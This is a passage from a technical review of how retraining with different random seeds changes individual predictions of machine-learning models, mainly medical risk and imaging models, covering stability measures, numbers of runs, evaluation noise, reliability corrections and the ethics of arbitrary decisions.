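$$\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{r=1}^{R}(p_{ir}-\mu_i)^2}$$

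Here $p_{ir}$ is the score of case $i$ in run $r$, and $\mu_i$ is that case's average score. C has the largest standard deviation, at 0.15, and D the smallest, at 0.01. But D's average score is only 0.025, so a change of 0.01 is large relative to D's risk.

The coefficient of variation, $\sigma_i/\mu_i$, is the spread divided by the average. It is 0.52 for both C and D, because D's scores are C's divided by 12, in a different order. The coefficient is useful if doctors care about relative risk but misleading if they care about absolute risk, since D's predicted risk is at most 4% in every run.

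Standard deviation and coefficient of variation can rank the stability of predictions differently, especially for rare conditions. In the 50 chest X-ray runs of Zech and colleagues, hernia had an average score of 0.002 and the smallest standard deviation of the 14 findings, 0.001, but its average coefficient of variation was 0.61. Infiltration had an average score of 0.172 and the largest standard deviation, 0.042, but the lowest average coefficient of variation, about half that of hernia.

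Zech and colleagues also used the natural logarithm of the ratio of the highest score to the lowest, $\ln(P_{\max}/P_{\min})$. It is zero if the score never changes, 0.69 if the highest score is double the lowest, and 1.39 if it is four times the lowest, as for C and D. It ignores all scores between the highest and lowest, and it is very sensitive to scores near zero. If run 2 had given D a score of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the value would rise from 1.39 to 3.69, although few doctors would treat a patient differently at a risk of 0.1% than at 1%.

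The percentile-rank range compares a patient's scores with everyone else's. Zech and colleagues took the percentile ranks of a patient's highest and lowest scores among all the scores that the runs gave for that finding, and subtracted the lower rank from the higher. Among the 16 scores in the example, B's highest, 0.60, is at the 75th percentile and its lowest, 0.40, is at the 50th, so the range is 25 points. This measure suits a hospital that uses the model to decide whose X-ray a radiologist reads first. But where many patients have nearly the same score, a tiny change in score can produce a large change in rank. Hernia scores hardly moved in absolute terms, but their average percentile-rank range was 49 points, the widest of any finding.

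Miller and Blume's other measure, the empirical prediction interval width (ePIW), is the width of the range that contains the middle 95% of a patient's scores:

$$\mathrm{ePIW}_i = Q_{0.975}(p_{i1},\dots,p_{iR}) - Q_{0.025}(p_{i1},\dots,p_{iR})$$

$Q_{0.975}$ is the value that 97.5% of the scores fall below. With 100 runs, the width leaves out two or three scores at each end, so one freak run has little effect. With four runs, there are too few scores to leave any out, so the width is nearly the same as the highest score minus the lowest.

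| Patient | SD | Coefficient of variation | $\ln(P_{\max}/P_{\min})$ | Percentile-rank range | ePIW | eDFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 19 points | 0.08 | 0 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 25 points | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.52 | 1.39 | 31 points | 0.34 | 0 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.52 | 1.39 | 19 points | 0.03 | 0 |

Which patient has the least stable prediction depends on the measure. Only B's treatment would change, C's estimated risk changes the most in absolute terms, and D's changes as much as C's only in relative terms. The right measure depends on whether the hospital uses the model's answer, its risk estimate or its ranking.

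Miller and Blume also found in real data that unstable scores and unstable decisions can occur in different patients. They trained models to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, using a threshold of about 7% risk. The neural networks' risk estimates varied most for high-risk patients, who were so far above the threshold that their classification rarely changed. In simulated data with a threshold near 53%, mostly the same patients had unstable risk estimates and unstable classifications.

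In the simulation, Miller and Blume trained each model 100 times on the same 500 cases. A network with two hidden layers had an ePIW of 0.137 for patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, and 0.036 for patients whose true risk was below 10%. An average over all patients would hide this difference. Logistic regression had an ePIW of zero when fitted with a deterministic method. Redrawing the 500 cases gave the same network an ePIW of 0.491, so these figures don't support Miller and Blume's description of the seed's effect as comparable to that of redrawing the training data.

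Their definition covers only runs whose loss on the test set is close to the best. Dropping failed runs makes training look more stable, so two studies that treat failures differently can't be compared directly.

### How many runs

Measures that subtract the lowest prediction from the highest grow with the number of runs, because a new run can widen the range but never narrow it. The second column of the next table gives the average range of several draws from a normal distribution, in standard deviations. The third column concerns a patient whom 10% of all runs would classify as positive and the rest as negative.

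| Runs | Expected highest minus lowest | Chance that the patient gets the same answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 SD | 82% |
| 3 | 1.7 SD | 73% |
| 5 | 2.3 SD | 59% |
| 10 | 3.1 SD | 35% |
| 30 | 4.1 SD | 4% |
| 50 | 4.5 SD | 0.5% |
| 100 | 5.0 SD | under 0.01% |

A study with 50 runs will report a range almost twice as wide as a study with 5 runs of the same configuration. Zech and colleagues found an average $\ln(P_{\max}/P_{\min})$ of 2.45 across 50 runs, so a typical patient's highest score was nearly 12 times the lowest. The expected range of 50 normally distributed values is about 4.5 standard deviations, and dividing 2.45 by 4.5 gives a standard deviation of 0.54 on the logarithmic scale. This matches their average coefficient of variation of 0.543, as it should when scores vary roughly normally on that scale. With five runs, the same networks would have given about 1.27,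 or a ratio of about 3.5 to 1.

The percentile-rank range has the same problem. The ePIW has it to a lesser degree because its expected value levels off. For normally distributed scores, it is about 2.2 standard deviations with 5 runs and 3.7 with 100, and it approaches 3.9 as runs are added. The standard deviation barely has the problem, though with three runs it is about 11% too low on average. The expected values of average disagreement and eDFR don't depend on the number of runs, so these are the safest measures to compare across studies.

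Two runs may be enough to estimate average disagreement. If the test set has 10,000 cases and retraining changes 5% of the answers independently, one pair of runs estimates that rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. Identifying the patients whose predictions are unstable takes many more runs. With five runs, more than half of the patients in the table's last column would appear perfectly stable, and the standard deviation of one patient's score would be uncertain by about a third of its value.

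Studies of aggregate performance also tend to use too few runs to show rare failures. Most use three to ten, according to Coakley and Gundersen. In their own experiments, with 100 runs each, 71 of 122 performance distributions differed detectably from a normal curve, 39 of them substantially. Of those 39, 37 came from time-series forecasting, where unusually bad runs were nearly three times as common as in image classification. A mean and standard deviation from five runs would not reveal this tail of bad runs.

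Repeated training takes a lot of compute, which Miller and Blume list as the first limitation of their method. For language models, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes a method that takes less compute, measuring how much a benchmark score varies across the last few saved versions of a single run. This may work for a benchmark score, but it probably underestimates how much individual predictions change between runs, since Fort and colleagues found that saved versions from one run made much more similar predictions than separate runs did.

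### Training variation and evaluation noise

The numbers in the table so far are fixed once training ends. But when a language model samples its answers, researchers usually ask the same question several times and record the share of correct answers, which can change if they ask again.

If a trained model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly and researchers sample 32 answers, the share of correct answers has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/32}$, or 0.088, from sampling alone. If the shares from separately trained models have a standard deviation of 0.10, their variance is 0.0100, of which 0.0078 is evaluation noise. Training accounts for the remaining 0.0022, a standard deviation of 0.047.

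The formula holds only if the answers are independent, so it is more reliable to measure evaluation noise by evaluating one finished model repeatedly and seeing how much its results vary. This is worth doing even with greedy decoding, because *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports that repeated greedy evaluations with the same prompts gave different scores.

Evaluation noise in total scores is often small. In *Projected Distillation*, three training runs of the same method scored 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on a set of mathematics problems, while resampling one finished model's answers typically changed its score by about 0.006. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a study of object-detection models, re-evaluating a finished model changed its score by at most 0.51 points on any dataset, while the standard deviation between training runs was 12% to 43% of the average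 score.

The results are very different for individual questions. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model five times on 1,023 mathematics problems. In each run, they labelled a problem difficult if the model solved it in at most 10% of its sampled attempts. They then compared the runs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of problems labelled difficult in both runs divided by the number labelled difficult in at least one.

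With 32 attempts per problem, the lists from two training runs overlapped by 0.751 on average, while the lists from two evaluations of the same finished model overlapped by 0.798. Disagreement, meaning one minus the overlap, was therefore 0.249 between runs and 0.202 between evaluations. Evaluation noise alone thus produced about 81% as much disagreement as there was between training runs with different seeds. With 128 attempts, disagreement was 0.166 between runs and 0.123 between evaluations, a ratio of about 74%.

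The first percentage comes from ten pairs of runs and the second from a single pair, so they are not directly comparable. They also don't show that training caused the other 19% or 26%, because the effects of two sources of variation on a list's membership don't simply add up. Still, anyone who compared the five runs without evaluating the same model twice would have attributed most of the evaluation noise to the seed.

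Noise largely cancels in a total score, but each problem's label depends on its own 32 attempts. A problem the model solves about 10% of the time can therefore fall above or below the cut-off by chance.

Chakma and colleagues also calculated how many attempts would make the lists repeatable. They estimated how the problems' true success rates were distributed, then worked out how often two evaluations would agree.

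| Attempts per problem | Expected overlap of two lists from the same model |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.81 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
| 242 | 0.90 |
| 2,111 | 0.95 |

They had data for only 128 attempts, so the last two rows, which give the attempts needed to keep the overlap at 0.90 and 0.95, are projections. To test the method, they made predictions for 40 and 64 attempts before sampling the answers. The measured overlaps, 0.845 and 0.874, were within the predicted intervals but about 0.03 above the central predictions. The numbers depend on how many problems lie close to the cut-off, so they would differ for another model or set of questions.

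It is also better to pool all the attempts and apply the cut-off once than to apply it to separate blocks. Judging each problem once on all 128 attempts gave an overlap of 0.877. Splitting the same attempts into four blocks of 32, and counting a problem as difficult only if it met the cut-off in all four, gave 0.791.

### Separating the sources in one design

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of a finished model's results into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the sampling of answers. For example, two models can both score 50% on average, but if one always gets the same half of the questions right and the other has a 50% chance on every question, the first model's variance comes only from the choice of questions and the second's only from sampling. Only the second model would give different answers if asked again.

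Training runs can be added to the same analysis. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained small agents to find and pick up an object on a map. There were 60 runs, covering two designs with 30 seeds each, and every finished agent played the same 64 test maps in several evaluations. In the terms used here, the result of run $r$ on case $i$ in evaluation $e$ is

$$y_{rie} = \mu + a_r + b_i + (ab)_{ri} + \varepsilon_{rie}$$

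The run effect $a_r$ is how much better or worse a run does on every case, and the case effect $b_i$ is how easy the case is for every run. The combined effect $(ab)_{ri}$ is how much better or worse a run does on a particular case than its general ability would suggest, and $\varepsilon_{rie}$ is evaluation noise. Cases whose predictions change while accuracy stays the same show up mainly in $(ab)_{ri}$.

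Once each variance is known, the variance of an average score over $R$ runs, $n$ fixed cases and $E$ evaluations follows:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}\times\text{case}}}{Rn} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{RnE}$$

Adding runs reduces all three terms, adding cases reduces only the last two, and adding evaluations reduces only the last. If $V$ is the variance of the difference between two designs trained with the same seed, detecting a true difference of $\delta$ in 80% of studies takes about $7.85\,V/\delta^2$ seeds.

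Reveron-Fonseca needed about ten seeds to detect a 10-point difference in the share of maps solved, but about a hundred for a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had learned the task. The verdict needed more because 76% of its variance between runs was evaluation noise. A verdict that depends on crossing a threshold in a few small evaluations can change even when the model does not.

### Correlations between noisy scores

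Researchers often want to know whether two models find the same cases difficult, or whether the same patients are unstable under two configurations. Noise in either set of scores makes the correlation between them look weaker than it is. The remedy begins with reliability, the share of the differences between cases that would reappear in another run. If the true differences have variance $\tau^2$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, one run has reliability $\rho_1$ and the average of $K$ runs has reliability $\rho_K$:

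$$\rho_1 = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}, \qquad \rho_K = \frac{K\rho_1}{1+(K-1)\rho_1}$$

If half the variance comes from noise, the reliability of one run is 0.5 and that of an average of four runs is 0.8. Charles Spearman's correction, from 1904, divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{obs}}}{\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}}$$

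An observed correlation of 0.45 between two sets of scores that each have reliability 0.6 becomes 0.75.

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses this relationship to rule out noise as the explanation for a weak correlation between models. It tests how irrelevant text added to a question changes the answers of eight language models. The questions affected in one model were almost unrelated to those affected in another. The paper measures reliability by splitting each model's repeated answers into two halves and correlating the halves. After adjusting for the smaller number of answers in each half, reliability was at least 0.75 for every model on one benchmark. Noise at that level shrinks a correlation by at most a quarter, so it could not have hidden a strong relationship.

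The correction fails when reliability is close to zero, because it then divides by a tiny number. Li and Ni (2026, *Measured or Real?*) correlated two measures of how difficult training pictures are within each of 100 classes, using scores averaged over two seeds. The corrected correlation was greater than 1, the maximum possible for a true correlation, in 70 classes, and the largest was about 24,000. They proved that the corrected correlation has infinite expected squared error even if the correlation and the reliabilities come from different seeds.

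Li and Ni apply the correction only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and they divide by the upper end of each reliability's confidence interval to keep the result from becoming absurdly large. In simulations with 500 cases, this more than halved the squared error of the uncorrected correlation. They also warn that the two scores should come from runs with different seeds, because an unusual run can shift both scores in the same direction and raise the correlation.

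### Comparing whole distributions of scores

Accuracy and disagreement depend only on which side of the threshold a score falls. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* instead compares all of a model's outputs with those of a typical run. Each output is a logit gap, the difference between the network's raw outputs for the two classes. Its sign gives the predicted class, and its size indicates how confident the network is.

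The method turns one model's logit gaps over the test set into a cumulative curve, which gives the share of cases below each value. The average of the curves from many runs serves as a reference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest vertical distance between the model's curve and the reference, without assuming that the outputs follow any particular distribution.

With thousands of cases, that test rejects a model over even trivial differences. The researchers therefore calculate a trimming level, the smallest share of the model's outputs they must ignore for the test to accept the model as typical. A level near zero means the model behaves like the average run.

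They applied this to small networks that sorted pictures into two groups. Two networks had accuracies of 91.1% and 91.2% but trimming levels of 0.002 and 0.201. Their accuracies did not show that the second network was unusual. It disagreed with the other runs on an average of 552 of the 8,000 test pictures, compared with 472 for the first.

The trimming level depends on the distribution of outputs over the test set, not on which case got which output, so two patients could swap scores without affecting it. When both initial weights and data order varied, pairs of networks with trimming levels of at most 0.05 still disagreed on 327 to 591 pictures, or about 4% to 7%. The method can identify an unusual run, but the table is still needed to see what happened to a particular patient's prediction.

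The researchers recommend trying at least 30 seeds because every average of 30 or more networks had a trimming level of at most 0.05, compared with 77% of averages of three. The figure of 30 comes from one small network and one task, so it is a rule of thumb.

### Safe and risky uses of seeds

Bethard identifies three safe and two risky ways that language researchers use random seeds. The safe uses are trying several seeds and keeping the one that does best on validation data, combining models trained with different seeds, and measuring how sensitive a model is to its seed. The risky uses are fixing a single seed and comparing two designs by varying only the seed. Of the 85 papers Bethard reviewed, 37 used seeds safely and 48 used them in a risky way, with 24 papers in each risky group.

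The main objection to using a single fixed seed is that it may give a worse model than the design can produce. Bethard objects to comparing designs by varying only the seed, which other researchers had recommended. In Bethard's view, a design includes all the settings one might choose for it, such as the learning rate, so varying only the seed samples a small and biased part of the possible models. If the aim is to compare the best version of each design, most of the seeds produce models that nobody would use.

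What to vary between runs depends on the question. A hospital that has settled on one configuration and wants to know what another run of it would produce should vary only the seed. Bethard would count that as a sensitivity analysis. Jordan's test with two halves of a test set also showed that, for well-trained networks, the advice to choose the best seed is weaker than it looks.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos treat reruns with new seeds as a control condition, to measure how much results differ when only the seed changes. The same reasoning applies to individual predictions. If a hospital updates its training data and the new model changes 6% of predictions, it needs to know how many would have changed if it had retrained on the old data with a new seed. If the answer is 5%, the update itself had little effect.

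### What to report

The ± in a result such as "0.69 ± 0.01" can mean several things. In some tables of *Projected Distillation*, it is the standard error over repeated evaluations of one trained model, and in others it is the standard error over three training runs. Only the second reflects how scores vary between training runs. Even that standard error shrinks as runs are added, because it measures the uncertainty of the average. A hospital that will train and use one model needs the standard deviation across runs, which measures how far a single run is likely to be from the average.

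Miller and Blume suggest a checklist for medical models. It covers how widely a patient's risk estimate varies, how often the patient's classification changes, whether some groups or levels of risk are less stable than others, and which modelling choices cause the instability. Together with the problems described above, this suggests that a study of individual predictions should state:

- the number of runs, and whether it left out any failed ones
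- what varied between runs (initial weights, data order, arithmetic or the training data) and what stayed fixed; attributing change to one source takes runs that vary only that source
- the average disagreement between pairs of runs, with the accuracy and the decision threshold
- the standard deviation or ePIW of individual scores, broken down by level of risk and by patient group, with the values for the least stable patients as well as the average
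- for sampled answers, the number of samples per question and the result of re-evaluating one finished model

Publishing the table of cases and runs would be better still. Other researchers could then calculate whichever measure they need. They could also compare a study of 50 runs fairly with a study of 5 by drawing 5 of the 50 runs at random.

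## How far predictions for individual patients move

Zech and colleagues trained a chest X-ray model 50 times, changing only the order of the training cases. An X-ray's percentile rank for a given finding differed by 43 points on average between its lowest and highest runs, while the AUC for most findings varied by about 0.01. Medical researchers have since looked for the same effect in hospital records, other kinds of scan and simulated patients, and have found it each time, though its size varies greatly.

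### Chest X-rays

The model was a replica of CheXNet, which other researchers had trained on the same public X-rays and compared with radiologists. Zech and colleagues ran all 50 copies on the same 22,433 test X-rays. Across the copies, the standard deviation of an X-ray's score averaged 54% of its mean. One X-ray's pneumonia score ranked at the 48th percentile in one run and at the 95th in another. If radiologists read X-rays in order of score, a different shuffle alone would move this patient from the middle of the queue to near the front.

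A hospital that retrains once should expect a smaller change than the 43-point range found across 50 runs. If a patient's rank varied roughly normally across runs, two runs would differ by about 11 points on average.

To measure how far AUC moved, the team discarded the highest and lowest of the 50 values for each finding and took the range of the rest. This range was between 0.004 and 0.023 for 13 of the 14 findings. The table shows six findings.

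| Finding | Average coefficient of variation | Average percentile-rank range | Mean AUC | Width of AUC range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.52 | 30.9 points | 0.883 | 0.004 |
| Infiltration | 0.30 | 42.5 points | 0.712 | 0.009 |
| Nodule | 0.44 | 49.3 points | 0.772 | 0.011 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.72 | 46.5 points | 0.873 | 0.012 |
| Pneumonia | 0.40 | 45.1 points | 0.760 | 0.023 |
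| Hernia | 0.61 | 49.4 points | 0.911 | 0.067 |

A finding's AUC range is a poor guide to how much its scores and ranks varied. Pneumothorax had the most variable scores of the 14 findings, relative to the size of the scores, but its AUC was about as steady as that of nodules. Patients' ranks for hernia moved about as much as their ranks for nodules, and hernia's AUC range stands out only because it had so few positive cases.

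Zech and colleagues also checked whether the usual error bars on AUC are wide enough to cover retraining. DeLong's method and bootstrapping both use one model's scores to estimate how much its AUC would change with a different sample of test patients. The comparison used a smaller test set of 792 X-rays, similar to the one radiologists had labelled for CheXNet. On this set, retraining moved AUC by 0.018 to 0.082, and DeLong's intervals were wider for every finding, at 0.065 to 0.137. Of the 700 intervals (14 findings, 50 runs), 698 contained the average AUC across runs.

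They conclude that researchers can keep using these methods to compare networks. That seems right for AUC, though they did not repeat the check on the full test set, where DeLong's intervals would be narrower. But a DeLong interval doesn't show how much individual scores change between runs. It depends on the spread of one run's scores, so it would be the same even if retraining left every patient's score unchanged.

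### Diagnoses that depend on the seed

Zech and colleagues set no decision threshold, so their figures do not show how many diagnoses would have changed. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) counted changed diagnoses in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They trained 1,500 classifiers on five kinds of medical image, with 50 seeds for each combination of dataset and network. Within each combination, the seed set only the starting weights of the final layer, and everything else was identical and deterministic.

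A picture counted as unstable if at least one of the 50 models gave it a different diagnosis from the rest. In the most stable combination, the ConvNeXt network on pictures of blood cells, 1.2% of test pictures were unstable. In the least stable, EfficientNet-B2 on breast ultrasounds, 50% were. The blood-cell models had 11,959 training pictures and were right 99% of the time, while the ultrasound models had 546 and were right about 88% of the time.

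The 50% figure counts every ultrasound on which at least one of the 50 models disagreed, so a hospital that retrained the ultrasound model once would see fewer predictions change. As a rough rule, two runs disagree about as often as a single run is wrong, which would mean a different answer for about one ultrasound in nine.

Researchers now often train a model with several seeds, but many report only the spread of the aggregate metrics. *BrainFusionNet*, a 2026 paper on finding tumours in brain scans, reports accuracy of 99.75% to 99.87% and AUC of 0.9992 to 0.9995 across five seeds, and concludes that the network has "negligible sensitivity to random initialisation". The diagnoses must have been stable in this case because accuracy was so high. Each run was wrong on at most 0.25% of scans, so two runs could disagree on at most 0.5%. Similar accuracy and AUC across seeds are not enough to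 establish this, since two runs with 85% accuracy could disagree on up to 30% of diagnoses.

*Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026), on deaths in intensive care, also trains its model with five seeds and reports the mean and standard deviation of the metrics. But it treats the average of the five models' scores as the version a hospital would use.

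### Risk scores from hospital records

In *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019) trained 200 networks to predict whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital. The networks read each patient's drugs, laboratory results and clinical notes in time order, and differed only in their random seeds. Their AUC averaged 0.862 with a standard deviation of 0.003, but for some patients the predicted risk of death differed by as much as 57.5 percentage points between networks.

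Scores varied more for patients who died, for whom a warning matters most, than for those who survived. They also varied more in older age groups, where more patients died, and slightly more for women, who had a slightly higher death rate.

Some seeds also favoured one group over another. Dusenberry and colleagues measured each of the 200 networks separately on men and on women, using the area under the precision–recall curve, which reflects how well a model finds the rare positive cases without raising false alarms. The two results had a correlation of -0.44, so networks that did better than average on men tended to do worse than average on women. If the differences came only from independent luck on separate patients, the correlation would be near zero. The correlations between the oldest quarter of adults and other age groups were also negative, but weaker (between -0.18 and -0.37). These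 correlations don't measure how much each group gains or loses.

D'Amour and colleagues found that the seed also affects how a model responds to irrelevant changes in a patient's record. They tested networks that warn of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, by altering the recorded time of day and the mix of laboratory tests ordered, which depend more on how a hospital works than on how ill the patient is. Some decisions flipped in every network, but in two networks that differed only in their seeds, the flips mostly occurred in different patients or at different times. An audit of one network would therefore have mostly identified the wrong patients or times for the other.

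### New seeds compared with new patients

In Miller and Blume's figures, the effect of changing the seed is closer to that of redrawing the training data with 5,000 training cases than with 500. They describe the two effects as comparable, which does not fit their figures for 500 cases.

Each simulated patient had five measurements, two of them unrelated to the outcome, and all the models were about 73% to 74% accurate. The table shows the ePIW for patients with a true risk of 40% to 50%, for both sizes of training set. The ePIW is the width, in percentage points, of the band that contains the middle 95% of a patient's scores.

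| Model | 500 cases: new seeds | 500 cases: new data | Ratio | 5,000 cases: new seeds | 5,000 cases: new data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, deterministic fitting | 0 | 26.0 | 0% | 0 | 8.1 | 0% |
| Logistic regression, stochastic gradient descent | 8.3 | 24.0 | 35% | 10.5 | 11.4 | 92% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 10.7 | 38.9 | 28% | 6.9 | 12.8 | 54% |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 13.7 | 49.1 | 28% | 9.3 | 15.4 | 60% |

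With 500 training cases, new seeds produced 28% as much spread as new data did. Variance is proportional to the square of the spread, so they produced only about 8% as much variance. With 5,000 cases, new seeds produced 54% to 60% as much spread as new data, or roughly 30% to 35% as much variance. The paper illustrates its claim with the figures for 500 cases, where the two effects differ most.

The ratio rises with more cases mainly because the spread from new data shrinks quickly. For the two-layer network, ten times as many cases cut that spread by more than two thirds, but cut the spread from new seeds by only about a third. A hospital with a large dataset can therefore expect the seed to cause a larger share of the remaining instability.

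The second row complicates another of Miller and Blume's conclusions, that neural networks are much less stable than logistic regression, a simpler model with one weight per measurement. With 5,000 cases, logistic regression fitted by stochastic gradient descent varied more between seeds than either neural network. It was the least stable of the four models in every tenth of true risk except the lowest and highest. The loss of logistic regression has a single minimum, so its runs probably differed only because each minibatch moves the weights in a slightly different direction, and training stopped while they were still moving around the minimum. So some of the instability that the paper attributes to flexible models comes from the way they are trained.

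The heart-attack data, from a large trial of clot-dissolving drugs called GUSTO-I, do not settle this. Neural networks again varied more than logistic regression, but here the logistic model was fitted only by the deterministic method, for which new seeds change nothing. The data do show how little an aggregate metric can reveal. The models were 92% to 93% accurate, but about 7% of patients died within 30 days, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would do as well.

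### Different methods are a different experiment

Studies that compare different kinds of model do not measure the effect of retraining the same model, though they are easily mistaken for evidence of it. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) compares five models that estimate the chance that a patient with leg symptoms has deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein. All five were built from the same six facts about each of 6,087 patients, 19% of whom had a clot, but with different techniques: two forms of logistic regression, a random forest (which takes a vote among many decision trees), a support vector machine and a small neural network.

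The AUCs were similar, from 0.81 to 0.84, but the risk estimates were not. Doctors usually investigate further if the risk exceeds 2%. For one patient, the estimates were 0% from the random forest, 1.1% and 2.8% from the two logistic regressions, 1.2% from the neural network and 10% from the support vector machine. Whether that patient would usually get more tests therefore depended on the technique. Another patient's estimates ranged from 3% to 37%, all above the threshold.

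The team did not retrain any of the models with different seeds, so these differences don't show what a new seed would do. The techniques make different assumptions, and some did worse than others. The random forest overestimated risk and the support vector machine underestimated it. A hospital could discover this by comparing predictions with outcomes and would then have a reason to reject those models, but it has no such reason to reject one seed in favour of another.

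Even the network that Yusufujiang and colleagues call well calibrated looks doubtful at the 2% threshold for clearing patients. About 5% of the patients it cleared had a clot, but fewer than 2% should have if its low estimates were accurate. The five models were also tested on the patients used to develop them, which tends to make flexible methods look better than they are.

Yusufujiang and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2020 comparison of methods by Li, Sperrin and colleagues. For patients whose ten-year risk of heart disease was about 10% according to QRISK3, a widely used British calculator, a random forest predicted 2.9% to 9.2% and a neural network predicted 2.4% to 7.2%. Both alternatives gave systematically lower risks, whereas retraining with a new seed would raise some patients' predicted risks and lower others'.

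### When a moving score changes a decision

A change in a patient's score matters for treatment only if it crosses the decision threshold. Suppose a patient's scores across runs are roughly normal, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the threshold is $\tau$. The share $q$ of runs that classify the patient as positive, and the chance that two runs disagree, are then

$$q = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-\tau}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{chance of disagreement} = 2q(1-q)$$

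| Distance of the average score from the threshold | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 43% |
| 1 standard deviation | 27% |
| 2 standard deviations | 4% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.3% |

With the 7% threshold for heart-attack patients, someone whose scores average 30% with a standard deviation of 5 points could get an estimate anywhere from about 20% to 40%, but practically every run would classify them as high-risk. For someone whose scores average 8% with a standard deviation of 1 point, the estimate would change little between runs, but two runs would classify them differently 27% of the time.

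Miller and Blume's simulation used 500 training cases and a threshold near 53%, and changed only the seed between runs. Two runs of the two-layer network disagreed on 8.3% of patients with a true risk of 50% to 60%, 2.2% of those between 30% and 40%, and fewer than 1% of those below 30% or above 70%.

The threshold can change as well. Dusenberry and colleagues gave each network its own threshold, set to catch 70% of deaths. This is realistic, since a hospital that retrains would probably reset its threshold, but it means that a patient's classification can change even if the score does not. They show one patient for whom the networks agreed on the decision and another for whom they were sharply divided.

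A patient's place in a ranking also depends on everyone else's score. Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022), in *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, studied a setting in which a care manager can contact only a fixed number of patients each month. They used records of about 1.58 million people from Stanford's hospitals to predict emergency admissions over the next 30 days, for any cause and for three specific diseases. For each task, they trained a neural network and a logistic regression ten times each, with different seeds.

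Kendall's $\tau$ measures how consistently two runs order pairs of patients. It is the share of pairs that both runs put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table gives the share of pairs reversed, calculated from $\tau$, ignoring ties.

| Admission for | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, neural network | Pairs reversed, logistic regression | Pairs reversed, neural network |
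|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any emergency | 0.905 | 0.912 | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| Chronic lung disease | 0.889 | 0.923 | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.827 | 0.892 | 4.7% | 20.6% |
| Heart failure | 0.872 | 0.879 | 0.7% | 5.8% |

The diabetes network had a much higher AUC than logistic regression, but two of its runs ranked about a fifth of all patient pairs in opposite orders. It had few positive examples to learn from, only 701 in about 5 million training and validation records. Logistic regression also varied between runs. Its weights always started at zero, so the differences must have come from the data order or the arithmetic. For lung disease, logistic regression was less stable than the network.

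When Lopez-Martinez and colleagues gave more weight to the patients at the top of the ranking, agreement improved for every model. For the diabetes network, $\tau$ rose from 0.59 to 0.83. Yet short lists of patients to contact overlapped less than long ones. Both results can hold because a patient near the top is reliably ranked ahead of the thousands near the bottom, and most pairs that include that patient are of this kind. But whether a patient makes a list of 30 can depend on coming 25th or 35th, and the order among patients with similar scores is much less reliable.

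The demographic makeup of the selected patients also changed between runs. On the emergency task, the share of women among the top 30 differed by 10 percentage points, or about three patients, between the highest and lowest of the ten runs. The share of white patients also differed by 10 points, the share of Asian patients by 6 and the share of Black patients by 4. The test set held only a tenth of all patients, so a list of 30 corresponds to about 300 people a month in the full population. The percentage-point differences would probably be smaller on the longer list, because more of the changes would cancel out.

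### Does it matter morally?

None of these studies followed patients whose care a model had influenced, and Lockfisch and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own work. The argument over harm is therefore about how the changed predictions would affect patients if hospitals acted on them.

Zech and colleagues appeal to the principle of justice in the Belmont Report, the American statement of ethical principles for research on people. They argue that an algorithm that treats identical patients differently may leave their care to "a multi-dimensional coin flip". Miller and Blume call this procedural arbitrariness, because a patient's eligibility for treatment can depend as much on the random starting weights as on the clinical data.

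Once trained, a classifier of this kind gives two identical patients practically the same score. The complaint that identical patients are treated differently therefore applies only if they go to hospitals with separately trained models, or if one arrives before a retraining and the other after it. For everyone else, the objection has to be that nobody can give the patient a reason for their classification. The model classified them as low-risk, an equally good model would have classified them as high-risk, and the hospital has the first model because of the random seed used in training.

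People disagree about whether a decision is wrong simply because it lacks a reason. Lockfisch and colleagues cite the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who argue that an isolated arbitrary decision is not necessarily a moral problem unless some other right requires decisions to be non-arbitrary. Lockfisch and colleagues think patients have such rights, namely to informed consent and to consistent, evidence-based treatment. They believe patients cannot meaningfully consent to a decision whose rationale varies unpredictably between equally valid models, but they leave open how far these rights extend.

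The defence begins with the fact that the runs are equally good overall. Before training, no patient has any reason to prefer one seed to another. And if a treatment decision changes only for patients near the threshold, the change costs them little. Suppose treatment brings a benefit $B$ to a patient who has the disease and a harm $C$ to one who does not. For a patient with true risk $p$, the expected gain from treatment is

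$$pB-(1-p)C=(B+C)(p-\tau), \qquad \tau=\frac{C}{B+C}$$

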